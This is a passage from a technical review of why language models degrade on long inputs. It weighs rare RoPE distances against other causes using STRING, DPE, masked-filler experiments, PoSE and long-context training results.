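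In Chroma's needle test, by contrast, the needle's position made no notable difference. Chroma tested mostly newer and stronger models with a single needle, and those models may have been trained enough on all the distances involved. If so, rare distances don't explain why they did worse as the text grew.

### Does practice at short distances carry over?

According to the standard argument, rare distances are harmful because they contribute little to the gradient. The gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, and training uses it to adjust the weights.

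*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* turns this into a lemma about a single attention score, between one token and an earlier one. Let p be the probability that a training example gives any feedback on this score. Suppose that the error never changes faster than B as the score changes, and that the score never changes faster than G as the weights change. The feedback through this score then contributes at most B · G · p to the average gradient. Over T training steps of size η, it moves the weights by at most

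η · T · B · G · p

This bound approaches zero as p does. The paper concludes that attention to distant tokens stays close to its random starting point.

That conclusion does not follow for RoPE, which has no separate weights for each position or distance. The same weights produce the queries and keys of all tokens, and RoPE then rotates them by angles fixed for each position. A training update based on a score at distance 100 therefore also changes the scores at distance 2,000. Learned position vectors are different, since the vector for position 2,047 changes only when a training text reaches that position.

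The lemma's proof ignores all feedback that comes through other scores, which is nearly all the feedback in a RoPE model. Long-distance attention in such a model changes a great deal during training, but training rarely tests whether those changes are useful at long distances.

The bound also doesn't show that learning at rare distances must fail. It grows with the number of training steps, so a distance that gets a twentieth of the feedback could catch up after twenty times as much training. An and colleagues' 2K model kept improving at longer distances, though slowly.

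Some practice evidently carries over from one distance to another. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) took models from several points in pretraining, adjusted RoPE's base, and trained them on another 10 billion tokens of long-context data at a length of 64,000 tokens. Even models with only 70 billion tokens of pretraining reached what the paper calls nontrivial long-context performance. That would be surprising if a model had to learn attention separately at every distance.

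But An and colleagues' 2K model fell far behind, so the transfer must be incomplete. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) suggests a reason. According to its theory, a model comes to rely on the RoPE rotation speeds that suit the distances between dependent words in its training data. If most of these distances are short, the model learns to rely on fast rotations, which are less suitable for locating something thousands of tokens back.

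### Under-trained rotations

Training also covers RoPE's slower rotations unevenly. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) uses the term "critical dimension" for the point where RoPE's number pairs stop completing a full turn within the training length. In the Llama 2 example, this point comes just after pair 45. On the simplest view, the pairs before it are safe on longer inputs.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LongRoPE2*, propose that some of these supposedly safe pairs are under-trained too. This could happen to pair 45, for example, because its single turn takes almost the whole training length, so only very distant tokens produce the last part of the turn. In full sequences, about 44% of token pairs fall in the first quarter of the turn and only about 6% in the last quarter, so training covers every angle but gives far fewer examples of the later ones.

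Even these counts may overstate how much useful practice models get at long distances. An and colleagues' models could retrieve over a distance of 1,280 tokens after training on a hundred billion token pairs that far apart. But a model learns little about using distant text from most of those pairs, because the next word usually depends on recent ones. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, gives this as part of the reasoning behind LongRoPE2. Few training samples contain a real dependence over a long distance, so models get useful practice with a narrower range of angles than the sequence lengths suggest.

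Shang and colleagues therefore look for the critical dimension by experiment instead of calculating it. They try many combinations of slowdowns for the different RoPE pairs, score each with a needle-based perplexity measure, and keep the better ones to vary further. They then train the model on a mixture of short texts with the original rotations and long texts with the slower ones, which protects its performance on short inputs.

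According to the survey, the method gave Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, an effective length of 128,000 tokens and preserved more of their short-input performance, but other models may not show the same results.

This success is only indirect evidence for under-training, which Shang and colleagues call a hypothesis. The search scores settings on how well the model finds needles, so it will select any setting that helps, whatever the reason. The extra training could also account for part of the gain.

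In the master's thesis *LLM2IR*, Yang (2026) also mentions under-trained positions as a possible reason retrieval worsens near the end of a model's window, but admits to having no satisfactory explanation.

### When more long examples don't help

If only position frequency mattered, a training mix with more long sequences should always be at least as good, because longer sequences contain more token pairs per training token at every distance above zero.

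*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compares two training mixes for models that read documents as page images. One used documents of 32 to 50 pages in their natural proportions, and the other was weighted towards examples close to the maximum of 128,000 tokens. Training on the natural mix gave scores 1.3 points higher on extracting one piece of information, 0.1 higher on extracting several and 1.7 higher on reasoning, although it contained fewer examples near the maximum. The differences are small, and both mixes contained plenty of long documents. The results suggest that variety in length matters as well as how often long examples appear, at least once they are no longer scarce.

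In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), lengthening the pretraining window improved next-token prediction at first, then made it worse. The best window depended partly on the length of the test texts, and performance tended to level off or decline once the window was roughly 10 to 100 times longer than the average text. More training at long distances evidently has drawbacks that position frequency doesn't explain.

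### A sudden drop near half the window

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, describe a much sharper decline. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, which has a 128,000-token window, on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions. Half came from SQuAD, which uses short Wikipedia passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which uses whole books and film scripts. They kept each text at its natural length to avoid side effects from cutting or padding.

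Wang and colleagues scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. The average F1 was 0.556 for inputs that filled 40% of the window and 0.302 at 50%, and it stayed low up to 95%. They put the threshold at 43.2% of the window, or about 55,000 tokens. They call the pattern "shallow long-context adaptation" and name the shortage of long training sequences as one of several causes.

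But they never measured the lengths in Qwen's training data, so they can't link the drop to rare distances. The study also covers only one model and one kind of task. Because they kept texts at their natural length, the longer inputs are different texts with different questions. NarrativeQA's books tend to be longer than its film scripts, for example, so some of the drop could come from harder material.

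The analysis has more serious faults. The team discarded every answer with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1, which removes complete failures and perfect answers from the averages. They looked for the threshold only between 30% and 60% of the window, so they could not have found it anywhere else. They present agreement among five detection methods as confirmation, but four of the five share the same filtering procedure. They also put the SQuAD inputs at under 1% of the window in one place and 5 to 10% in another, so the short end of their curve is in doubt.

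Wang and colleagues say that RoPE predicts a threshold at 49% of the window. They get this figure by treating RoPE as a single rotation that repeats after about 62,800 tokens, beyond which positions would look alike. But two positions look alike only if all of RoPE's rotations match. The paper's own formula also multiplies the 62,800 by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at 19 to 24%.

Even if the sudden drop is real, rare distances alone would not explain its shape. In full training sequences, a distance equal to 50% of the training length is only a sixth less common than one equal to 40%. Short documents make this decline in frequency steeper, but it is still gradual over that range, whereas Qwen's score fell by almost half.

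## What happens when positions are changed but the text is not?

RoPE takes position numbers as an input, so an experimenter can change them in a trained model without changing its weights or the text. As the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts, several models do better on long texts when the distances between tokens are made more familiar, and worse on short texts when the parts are numbered as if they were far apart. But performance on short texts also drops when the new numbers preserve the distances that seem to matter, which is harder for the hypothesis to explain.

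### How STRING renumbers a long text

An and colleagues call their method for replacing rare, long distances with frequent, shorter ones STRING (shifted rotary position embedding).

The STRING paper illustrates its method with a text of nine tokens. The ninth token attends to itself at distance 0, to the eighth token at distance 1, and so on back to the first token at distance 8. In a training sequence of nine tokens, distance 8 occurs once, distance 7 twice and distance 6 three times, while distance 0 occurs nine times. STRING drops distances 6, 7 and 8 as too rare to be useful, which leaves the ninth token without a distance to the first three tokens.

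STRING fills the empty places by moving the remaining distances back by three tokens. The first token gets distance 5, the second gets 4, and the sixth gets 0. The last three tokens keep their original distances of 2, 1 and 0.

The sixth token now appears to have the same position as the ninth. That would disrupt the model's writing, because fluent text depends heavily on the nearest words. STRING therefore adds a small number, W, to all the shifted distances, so that the nearest W tokens (counting the current one) stay closer than any shifted token. The table shows the ninth token's distances with W = 1.

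| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After dropping rare distances | – | – | – | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After shifting frequent distances | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding W | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding W brings distance 6 back, but in a text of realistic length W is negligible. In general, if S is the size of the shift, a token at distance d gets the new distance

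d, if d is less than S

d − S + W, if d is S or more

An and colleagues set S to a third of the training length and W to 128. For Llama 3.1, with its window of 128,000 tokens, S is about 42,000. A token 41,999 places back keeps its distance, the token just before it gets a distance of 128, and the first token of a full window gets a distance of about 86,000. Surprisingly, a model can work with this numbering even though many distances now occur twice, once for a nearby token and once for a token about 42,000 places further back.

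Every token still attends to as many others as before, and the computation is practically the same, so the strain explanation predicts no improvement.

### Gains on needle tests and benchmarks

An and colleagues first applied STRING to seven base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They used the four-number needle test from their training experiments, with texts as long as each model's training length.

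| Model | Training length | Original positions | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.3B (their own) | 2,000 | 56.6 | 84.6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,000 | 69.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,000 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| LWM 7B | 32,000 | 31.8 | 50.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 52.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Average | | 67.8 | 85.7 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 had almost nothing to gain. The other five models improved by 19 to 29 points, a large effect for changing only the position numbers.

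The results on RULER, the benchmark of 13 artificial tasks, are more varied. An and colleagues ran it at 128,000 tokens, with 500 test cases per task. Each cell shows the score with the original positions, followed by the score with STRING.

| Model | Needles (8 tasks) | Variable tracking (1) | Aggregation (2) | Question answering (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 → 94.0 | 70.4 → 88.1 | 36.2 → 37.6 | 58.8 → 62.7 | 77.0 → 80.0 |
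| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9 → 92.7 | 59.2 → 95.6 | 39.8 → 50.0 | 47.6 → 63.0 | 66.6 → 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.0 → 91.2 | 79.0 → 98.4 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 47.2 → 52.2 | 53.7 → 84.6 |

The two large models gained 15 and 31 points on average, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3. Its score on aggregation tasks, which require collecting information from all over the text, barely moved from 36, so rare distances are probably not what limits the small model on those tasks.

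In the same table, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with its original positions did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, and STRING brought it only slightly ahead. An and colleagues suggest that the frequent distances in large models have more unused potential. That could explain why the large models gained more, but not why the larger Llama started out so far behind.

At 128,000 tokens, both large models still scored below 85.6, the average required to pass RULER. They passed at 100,000 tokens, so by this standard STRING extended their effective context length from 64,000 to 100,000.

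InfiniteBench, a third benchmark, contains more realistic tasks, such as answering questions about novels. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 45.3 to 56.9, but most of that gain came from one artificial task, looking up the value for a given key, where the score rose from 2 to 76. Without that task, the average rises by about 4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's by less than 2. The gains on realistic tasks include 5.6 points on multiple-choice questions about novels and 0.8 on summaries. Rare distances therefore seem to matter much more for finding an exact item in a long text than for most of what people do with long documents.

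These gains are still strong evidence that failure does not depend only on the amount of processing. They don't rule out some role for accumulation, because STRING changes the distances both while the model reads the text and when it answers. If attention over rare distances adds small errors to the stored results and these add up, STRING would help by preventing the errors, but unfamiliar distances would still be their cause.

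### A related method, and newer models

*Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, but An is a co-author, so it isn't independent. Its method, DPE, also lets different RoPE pairs use different distances for the same token, whereas STRING gives each token one new distance.

To choose these distances, Lu's team used Llama 3 8B, which has a training length of 8,000 tokens. They divided its 64 RoPE pairs into eight groups and stretched the distances for one group at a time, up to 128,000 tokens, while holding the others at half the training length. Needle scores barely changed when they stretched the distances for the fastest or slowest pairs beyond the trained range, but performance collapsed immediately when they did the same for pairs of middling speed. This agrees well with Karypis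 and colleagues' finding that a single pair of middling speed caused the collapse in their models.

DPE then shortens distances only for the 48 pairs that contribute most to attention in each head. This worked slightly better than shortening them for all 64, so some of a model's calculations evidently work at unfamiliar distances.

Lu and colleagues report these scores on RULER at 128,000 tokens:

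| Model | Original positions | DPE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (trained to 8,000) | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.1 | 70.8 |

DPE raises Llama 3.1 70B's score by 20 points, compared with 15 for STRING. Lu and colleagues list Qwen2.5 7B's training length as 128,000 tokens, but its original score is so low that some of those positions may have been unseen rather than rare. DPE also has an advantage in this comparison, because the team chose its distances using needle tests and more than half of RULER consists of needle tests. Distances chosen this way could improve scores for reasons other than familiarity.

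Lu's team also gave the four-needle test to instruction-tuned models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.3 with its original positions and 97.3 with DPE. An's team had measured 66.0 for the base version, and STRING raised that score by 29 points. The two tests may differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of the failure that STRING repairs.

All the models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a test of STRING on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much current models would gain from it. Models with more training on long texts may have fewer distances rare enough to cause trouble.

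### Rare distances or long distances?

STRING replaces rare distances with ones that are more familiar but also shorter. Its success could mean that a distance of 120,000 tokens is hard because it was rare in training or because it is long.

There are theoretical reasons to think that length matters in itself. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (2026) analyses a single attention head and identifies a problem called positional insensitivity. The slow RoPE pairs remain predictable over long distances, but moving a token by one position changes their contribution too little for the head to distinguish neighbouring positions. This makes it harder to do tasks such as finding the word just before or after a target.

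Developers of long-context models commonly raise RoPE's base, which slows the rotation of most dimension pairs further. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that a higher base helps a model tell tokens apart over long distances but makes it worse at telling positions apart, and that no base preserves both abilities. These limits follow from how RoPE works, so more training at long distances would not remove them.

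Some of An and colleagues' results favour rarity over length as the explanation. In their training experiments, they compared two models at the same distance of 1,400 tokens, and the model trained on that distance less often took longer to learn it. They also tried STRING with values of S from a fifth to half of the training length. Scores improved as S grew, but the improvement slowed once S passed a third of the training length. If length were the only problem, bringing the farthest tokens even closer should have kept helping. However, scores can also level off because few errors are left to correct.

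Results from other methods of shortening distances suggest that both explanations are incomplete. An and colleagues adapted five such methods, including NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, to fit each text into two thirds of the model's training length. All five should have made remote tokens both nearer and more familiar, yet their average scores on the four-needle test were between 67.3 and 73.1, compared with 67.8 for the original positions and 85.7 for STRING. The team also tried four of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and all four slightly lowered its RULER score.

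The reason may be that these methods distort the spacing between remote tokens, and familiar distances probably help only if the spacing is familiar too. ReRoPE, one of the five, gives every token beyond a certain point the same distance, so their order is lost. Self-Extend groups neighbouring tokens and gives each group one distance. STRING keeps neighbouring tokens in the remote part of the text one step apart, as they were in training, except at the point where the shift begins.

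### Short problems with a gap in the middle

The masking experiment by Du and colleagues instead moves the parts of a short problem far apart. Besides the sums of three variables, they used school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). They also tried visible essays and blank space as filler between the facts and the question. In another version, they put the blank space before the facts and the question directly after the facts.

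The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. Without filler, its accuracy was about 97% on sums, 86% on GSM8K, 63% on MMLU and 57% on HumanEval.

| Filler | Sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Blank space between facts and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
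| Masked filler between facts and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Blank space before the facts | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little. The HumanEval figure for blank space between the facts and the question is also uncertain, because it is 19.4 in the paper's text and 31.7 in its table of results.

The losses with masked filler can't come from strain that the filler caused. The mask sets the attention weight on the filler to zero, so nothing the model computes from the filler can reach the question or the answer. In a replication on MMLU, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* removes even the masked filler and skips the position numbers it would have occupied. With 30,000 skipped positions, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B still lost between 11 and 18 points.

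But the empty gap is itself unfamiliar, so the long distance may not have caused the loss. In ordinary text, attention also divides its weight among the tokens in between, whereas the masked input has none there.

The results at shorter distances suggest that the gap itself causes much of the loss. With only 3,750 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 points each on sums and MMLU. A distance of 3,750 isn't rare for this model. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on sequences of 8,000 tokens before extending them to 128,000, and An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's needle scores got much worse only beyond about 90,000 tokens. The loss at 3,750 therefore can't be explained by rare distances, though it can be explained by an unfamiliar gap.

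The losses on sums also grew unevenly: 35 points at 7,500 masked tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000. Some of the unevenness may be chance, but if difficulty simply increased with distance, one would expect the losses to rise at each step.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* compares masked and visible filler in a needle test. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to recall a four-digit code from a text of 32,000 tokens filled with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99 when the model could attend to the filler, and between 0.48 and 0.54 when the same filler was masked. The distance to the code was the same in both cases, so the drop in this test came from the empty gap that masking left, and distance alone did almost no harm.

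This is also a problem for the strain explanation, since the model did far better with 32,000 tokens to process than with hardly any. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that Llama lost 12 points on GSM8K with visible essays and 20 with masked filler.

The gap doesn't harm every model equally, though. Masking had much less effect on Qwen2.5 0.5B, an even smaller model. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B lost 30 points with visible blank space but only 15 with masked filler, the reverse of Llama's pattern.

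### Blank space before the problem

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by position. The 30,000 blank tokens come before the facts, and the question comes right after the facts, so the distances within the problem are the same as in a short prompt. The attention scores between the question and the facts should also start out the same. Llama still lost up to 20 points, and Mistral up to 17.

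Comparison with the second row shows the effect of distance between the facts and the question. Distance added a lot to the loss on sums, where Llama lost 48 points with the blank tokens between the facts and the question and 20 with them in front of the facts. On GSM8K and MMLU, the losses were almost the same in both arrangements, so they came from the presence of the blank tokens rather than their position.

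This result seems at first to fit the strain explanation, because the model has processed 30,000 tokens before it reaches a problem whose internal distances are all familiar. One of Du and colleagues' examples even looks like a mistake caused by fatigue, although in that example the blank tokens come between the problem and a repetition of the question. The problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and gave up.

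If processing were to blame, however, the same amount of ordinary text should do similar damage. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* includes a small test of this on MMLU, with Qwen2.5 1.5B and inputs of 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked neutral text | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space lowered the score by 23 points, while the same length of neutral text lowered it by less than 2. The number of tokens was the same, so the difference must come from what the tokens were.

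Long runs of blank space are probably very rare in a language model's training data. Ordinary documents contain short runs, such as the indentation in computer code, but hardly any contain thousands of blank tokens in a row. If so, the blank filler that Du and colleagues chose to distract the model as little as possible is less familiar input than the essays it replaced. This would still be distribution shift, but in content instead of position.

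Repetition isn't always so harmful. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. Adding a long run of dots to the input lowered the scores of two versions of a model called LLaDA by at most 3 and 10 points. Adding extra mask tokens, which mark places for the model to fill in, lowered them by 23 and 27 points. In another model, Dream, dots and masks had similar effects. The harm seems to depend on the repeated token and the model, and results from diffusion models may not carry over to Llama or Mistral.

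A positional explanation is still possible, because the blank space changes some distances. Attention heads often put weight on the first tokens of an input when they have nothing useful to draw on. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes these "sink tokens" as placeholders that let a head avoid mixing in other tokens unnecessarily. The blank space keeps the facts and the question side by side but moves them 30,000 positions away from the start of the input. If the heads then have trouble using their sink, the answer could suffer. Du and colleagues did not test this. It would have to happen well within Llama's training length, whereas the breakdown that *Frayed RoPE* analyses occurs beyond it.

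Extra text can also change how a model answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave three newer models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the same mathematics problems with and without irrelevant context, and found that the context shortened their written reasoning. The researchers read the reasoning and saw no sign that the models had misunderstood the task. When prompts included a long irrelevant passage, Qwen3-32B's answers mentioned it only in brief remarks dismissing it as irrelevant. Shorter reasoning will sometimes lead to more wrong answers, even if neither distance nor strain plays a part. This can't explain the losses on MMLU, though, because Du and colleagues' prompt asked only for the number of the correct option.

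Blank space hurt the accuracy of the stronger commercial models in Du and colleagues' study much less, at least when it came between the facts and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on sums with up to 30,000 blank tokens. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 to 9 points, while Gemini gained 6 to 9. (The paper's figures for Claude are unreliable, because two different tasks have identical entries.) Du and colleagues connect both this result and the smaller models' losses to a positional bias from training. That is plausible, but the commercial models' training data is not public, and these models differ from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in many other ways.

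A more informative version of the experiment would replace the blank space before the problem with 30,000 tokens of ordinary, neutral text. If accuracy held up, the losses in the last row would be due to the strangeness of the blank tokens. If it fell just as far, neither blank tokens nor the distance between facts and question could be the cause. That result would support the strain explanation, but it would also fit attention dispersion and the growing distance to the start of the input.

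## What do gains from training on long inputs show?

STRING and similar methods don't change a model's weights, but developers more often train the model further on long texts. This usually helps, but the gain is weak evidence about the cause of long-context failure because both explanations predict it. Experiments are more informative when they change the position numbers during training but not the amount of text, or when they improve performance on long inputs without long training texts.

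### The usual recipe

Every token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling a sequence's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. To save money, developers train mostly on short sequences and add a long-context stage later. Two papers did much to establish this approach: *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu et al., 2024) and *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao et al., 2025), whose method is known as ProLong.

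*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical case. The models first trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The team then adjusted RoPE with YaRN and trained on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, using another 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion one. They applied YaRN only in the layers that attend to the whole text. The other layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so they never have to relate tokens that are far apart.

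Long documents, mostly scientific papers, made up only 34% of the data in this stage. In a smaller trial, a mix with 66% long data lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, while the 34% mix lowered them by 0.8 points. The team also inserted artificial exercises into some of the papers, such as counting how often a word occurs, because ordinary long documents rarely give a model practice in gathering information from across a text.

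Other recipes differ mainly in scale. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, reports extending the context from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps, each using 50 to 63 billion training tokens. RoPE's base rose from 500,000 to 4 million along the way. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that two steps are most common and that training budgets range from 20 billion to 800 billion tokens.

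*Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, twice its intended window of 128,000. A good reason for doing this is that distances near the limit of the window appear more often in longer sequences. Per training token, a full sequence of 256,000 tokens contains more than eight times as many token pairs at a distance of 120,000 as a full sequence of 128,000. The actual advantage was smaller, because the team built some of its longest sequences by joining four separate documents.

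### Long texts are not enough by themselves

Training on long inputs can produce very large gains. Tang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scores 0 on RULER at 128,000 tokens without any adjustment. With its positions scaled, it scores 12 using YaRN and 44 using Jet-Long. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77 with its original positions when An and colleagues tested it. *Olmo 3* reports that the Llama 3.1 models had 800 billion tokens of long-context training. The gap between 44 and 77 suggests that position scaling recovers only part of what training can, though the teams may have used different settings and Meta may have changed other things between the two releases.

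*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one model. With YaRN but no long-context training, the model's RULER scores dropped sharply as inputs grew to 64,000 tokens. After long-context training, the scores held up much better, though the paper still calls the overall performance "relatively limited". The model also needed a scaling factor of only 2 by then, instead of 16, so the improvement doesn't come from the training alone.

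How a model handles positions still matters when it trains on long texts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, compares three versions of long-context training. At 64,000 tokens, the version with YaRN in the full-attention layers scored 0.64 out of 1 on RULER, the version with a higher RoPE base in every layer scored 0.52, and the version with unchanged RoPE scored 0.33. A prompt-formatting problem lowered all the scores, so only the ranking is reliable. If long-context training worked mainly by getting a model used to long runs, the RoPE settings should have mattered much less.

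*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports RULER scores of only 12, 20 and 29 at 128,000 tokens for three 1-billion-parameter models trained on sequences of up to that length. The models differed in how they handled position. They were very small and had little training, but the result shows that training at a given length does not by itself make a model competent at it.

More long-context training does not always help either. After 30 billion tokens of it, or 0.3% of the amount used in pretraining, Mellum 2's scores were within about one point of their final values, which took almost four times as much long-context training to reach. But the Olmo team found that longer training kept improving scores, particularly on the longest inputs. We can't tell from either result how much training could eventually improve scores, but the Mellum result makes it unlikely that every remaining error comes from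 too little training.

### Practising remote positions with skipped numbers

PoSE (positional skip-wise training), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on remote positions without long texts by leaving gaps in the position numbers of short ones. For example, a text of eight tokens might get the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 100, 101, 102 and 103. The model trains on distances of 1 to 3 within each half and 97 to 103 between the halves. The gap varies randomly between texts, so over many texts the training covers a wide range of distances.

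Training a model only on short texts with gaps could help show whether long-context failure comes from unfamiliar input lengths or accumulated strain. Such a model never processes a long input during training, so any improvement on long inputs can't be tolerance built up by long runs.

PoSE may also provide better practice than real long texts, in which the model can learn from few of the distant token pairs. When a gap falls in the middle of a sentence, the second half still depends on the first, but the two halves now appear to be thousands of positions apart. The model has to use information at that distance to predict the next word.

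Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, compared this kind of training with standard long-context training. They extended Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with 4 billion tokens of books, and Qwen3 4B from 32,000 to 256,000 with 8 billion tokens of books and code. Unlike the original PoSE, their version used training texts that were already at the full target length and then added the gap in position numbers. Standard training and PoSE therefore used equally long texts and differed only in the position numbers.

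They also tested two versions of a method of their own, RoPE-perturbed self-distillation. The model processes each text twice, once with ordinary positions and once with altered ones. The training objective is

total loss = prediction loss + λ · KL

where the prediction loss comes from the ordinary pass, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the next-token probabilities of the two passes differ. The team set λ to 1. Only the altered pass receives corrections from the second term, so the model learns to make the predictions it would have made with ordinary positions.

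In the "skip" version, the altered positions contain a gap, as in PoSE. In the "cyclic" version, all position numbers move up by a random amount, and those that pass the end restart from zero. The table shows average benchmark scores. The team applied YaRN to all the models for inputs beyond the training length.

| Model and input length | Standard | PoSE | Skip | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 64,000 (training length) | 57.3 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
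| Llama, 128,000 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama, 256,000 | 23.9 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen, 256,000 (training length) | 67.0 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen, 512,000 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, 1 million | 45.3 | 44.6 | 50.4 | 49.6 |

For Llama, the difference between standard training and PoSE is evidence against a tolerance explanation. Both versions of the model were trained on the same long texts for the same number of steps, but the PoSE version scored 16 points higher at 128,000 tokens and 19 points higher at 256,000.

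PoSE also gained 10 points at the training length, where every position has been seen. The rarity of long distances between tokens could explain this. In full-length texts with ordinary numbering, about 6% of token pairs are at least three quarters of the text length apart. Adding a random gap of up to the full length to the numbering raises that share to about 26%.

But the results for Qwen don't fit, because PoSE gave it essentially no benefit at any length beyond 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues point out that Qwen was already close to the maximum on several tasks within its training length, which left less room for improvement. That doesn't explain the result at a million tokens, where the standard version scored only 45 and the PoSE version slightly less. Qwen started with a window four times as long as Llama's, so it may have had less to learn about remote positions, but the experiment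 doesn't test this.

The gains were uneven even for Llama. On one RULER task, which hides the needle among many similar ones, accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 31% with standard training, 71% with PoSE and 83% with the skip version. On variable tracking, standard training did best with 70%, followed by PoSE with 61% and the skip version with 44%.

### Familiar positions or less reliance on position?

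The cyclic version is a problem for the simplest account of these gains. Its position numbers never go past 64,000, so the model gets no practice with larger ones. The numbering also restarts from zero partway through a text, so later tokens get smaller numbers than earlier ones. This produces negative distances between tokens, which never occur in normal use because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Yet the cyclic version did slightly better than the skip version on Llama's longest inputs.

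The model therefore didn't need practice at the particular distances it later encountered. It probably learned to depend less on exact positions, which is the interpretation Li and colleagues favour. Two of their other tests support this. Increasing the largest gap from 32,000 to 128,000 positions made almost no difference to Llama's score at 64,000 tokens. After 200 training steps, the skip version scored 59.2, but the score was only 29.5 when the second pass had no position signal instead of altered positions, so the model still needs some information about order.

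To test whether any disturbance during training would have made the model more robust, the team ran two passes with ordinary positions and disturbed something else. After the same 200 steps, the standard version scored 47.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens. Random noise in the attention scores gave 49.6 and dropout (switching off randomly chosen internal values) gave 48.9, both far below the skip version. The skip version takes about 1.6 times as long per step as standard training, but giving the standard version 1.6 times as many steps helped very little.

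These results support the claim that a model's response to position contributes to long-context failure. They also suggest qualifying the unfamiliarity hypothesis, because an unfamiliar position may do harm only to the extent that the model has learned to rely on position.

### Training that makes long inputs harder

If models learn to rely on features of the lengths they train on, further training at short lengths could make them worse on long inputs. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) report this decline in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, always in sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and tested them at intervals on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

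With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a model's weights slightly during training, performance on these longer inputs peaked after roughly 6 to 15 billion tokens and then declined. Without weight decay, performance peaked later, after about 23 billion tokens, and the best RULER score was 55% higher. But that model's score then fell too, to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

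Vasylenko and colleagues call this length-based overfitting. A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it does worse on others. Here all the examples had the same length, so the model could adapt to that length as well as to the content. They found the same pattern in recurrent models, as earlier researchers had.

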